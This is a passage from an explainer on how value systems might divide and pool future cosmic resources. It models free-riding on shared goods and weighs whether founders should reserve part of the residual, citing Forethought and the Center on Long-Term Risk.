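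Advanced AI might help with definitions. A member of the AI Futures Project replied to one critic that AIs might be able to solve nearly all of these philosophical problems and that people should mostly let them. The member also conceded that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and might not happen by default. Even a perfect definition of torture would not settle how much preservationists' objections should count, which is a question about how to treat people who disagree.

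Timing is another difficulty. Forethought warns that a code that is too broad and too hard to change could block moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let rogue actors get around it. Since floors take effect at the outset, the least risky way to begin would be with a short, provisional list limited to irreversible harms.

### Goods that every system values a little

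The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends looking for projects that would be good for nearly everyone but not good enough for anyone to prioritize individually. No system would spend its floor on such a project alone, even if all would benefit from doing it together. Forethought's examples include scientific inquiry, relieving poverty and reducing the risk of extinction.

In Forethought's model, each party values a unit of spending on its own good at 1 and a unit of spending on the shared good at $m$. If $x_i$ is what party $i$ spends on itself and $g$ is what everybody together spends on the shared good, party $i$ gets

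$$u_i = x_i + m\,g$$

Suppose there are $N$ parties with one unit each. If they all spend their units on themselves, each gets 1. If they all fund the shared good, each gets $mN$, which is at least 1 only when $N \ge 1/m$. With $m = 1/100$, it takes 100 parties to break even.

| Parties acting together | Value to each from its own good | Value to each from the shared good |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.04 |
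| 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

If a thousand parties all contributed, each could become ten times better off, but a party that kept its unit while the other 999 contributed would do better still, getting 1 + 9.99, or 10.99. Forethought examines a contract under which each of 1,000 people pays a dollar if at least 900 sign. Success would give every signatory $9 worth of value for $1. Yet in the equilibrium Forethought calculates, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. Requiring everybody to sign would stop people from relying on the others, but then a single refusal would block the deal. People might even change their own values to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. A value system could do this fairly easily by revising its official creed.

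Forethought concludes that taxation is currently the best method. The founders of a scheme with floors could similarly reserve part of the residual for shared goods before anyone owns it, so no one could withhold a contribution.

### Should part of the residual be reserved?

Suppose the founders reserve a fraction $R$ of all resources. A linear system with weight $w_i$ would have received $w_i R$ of this for its own purposes, and it now gets a shared good that it values at $mR$. It gains only if

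$$m > w_i$$

In the invented case, the credence weights range from 10% to 40%. With $m = 1/100$, any linear system among the four would lose. If all four were linear, they would all gain only if they valued the shared good more than 40% as much as their own.

With a thousand systems of equal weight, a reserve of 10% would take 0.01% of all resources from each and give each a good worth 0.1%. Whether a reserve is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how many parties there are. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought guesses that $m$ could be anywhere from one in a million to 1, with each tenfold range equally likely. On that guess, there is an even chance that a thousand equal parties would be enough, and about a 10% chance that four would be. These chances improve if the people within each system also have projects of their own, because the relevant number of parties may then be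 in the billions.

An agent who is hedging has less use for a reserve. If J treats the value scales of the four theories as comparable and linear, dividing a unit of resources by credence gives her an expected value of

$$0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.315$$

A shared good would have to be worth at least 31.5% as much as each theory's favourite to match this. There is only one of her, so she can't multiply her contribution by finding partners.

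The main objection to a reserve is that there may be no good that every system values. Forethought often uses flourishing civilisations as its example, but preservationists want to keep those out of the galaxies, and suffering-focused systems would worry about suffering within them. Forethought acknowledges that a group might coordinate on something others dislike or on something worthless. Its examples are excessive punishment and leaving large regions of space as nature preserves. It doesn't expect this to outweigh the benefits, because most people's values are not directly opposed. But systems that are exceptions would still have to contribute resources to what they oppose. A reserve of 10% would also put two billion galaxies, twice a system's floor, under the control of whoever decided which goods counted as shared.

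Pooling resources also has a drawback for suffering-focused systems. Forethought notes that a group with a common goal may be easier to threaten with something that all its members dislike. It thinks the members would still benefit on balance, but that views concerned mainly with avoiding harm would bear more of the risk and get less of the gain.

A small reserve for things nearly every system needs is easier to defend. It could fund watchmen, research into physical dangers, and the moral inquiry that no linear system would fund. A ten-thousandth of all resources is 2 million galaxies, which should be ample, and the trustee could return anything unspent when the residual is divided. Systems that wanted something more ambitious could contract for it afterwards, with the watchmen enforcing the terms. Many of those contracts would fail because of free-riding, but preservationists would not have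 to give up resources for other people's cities.
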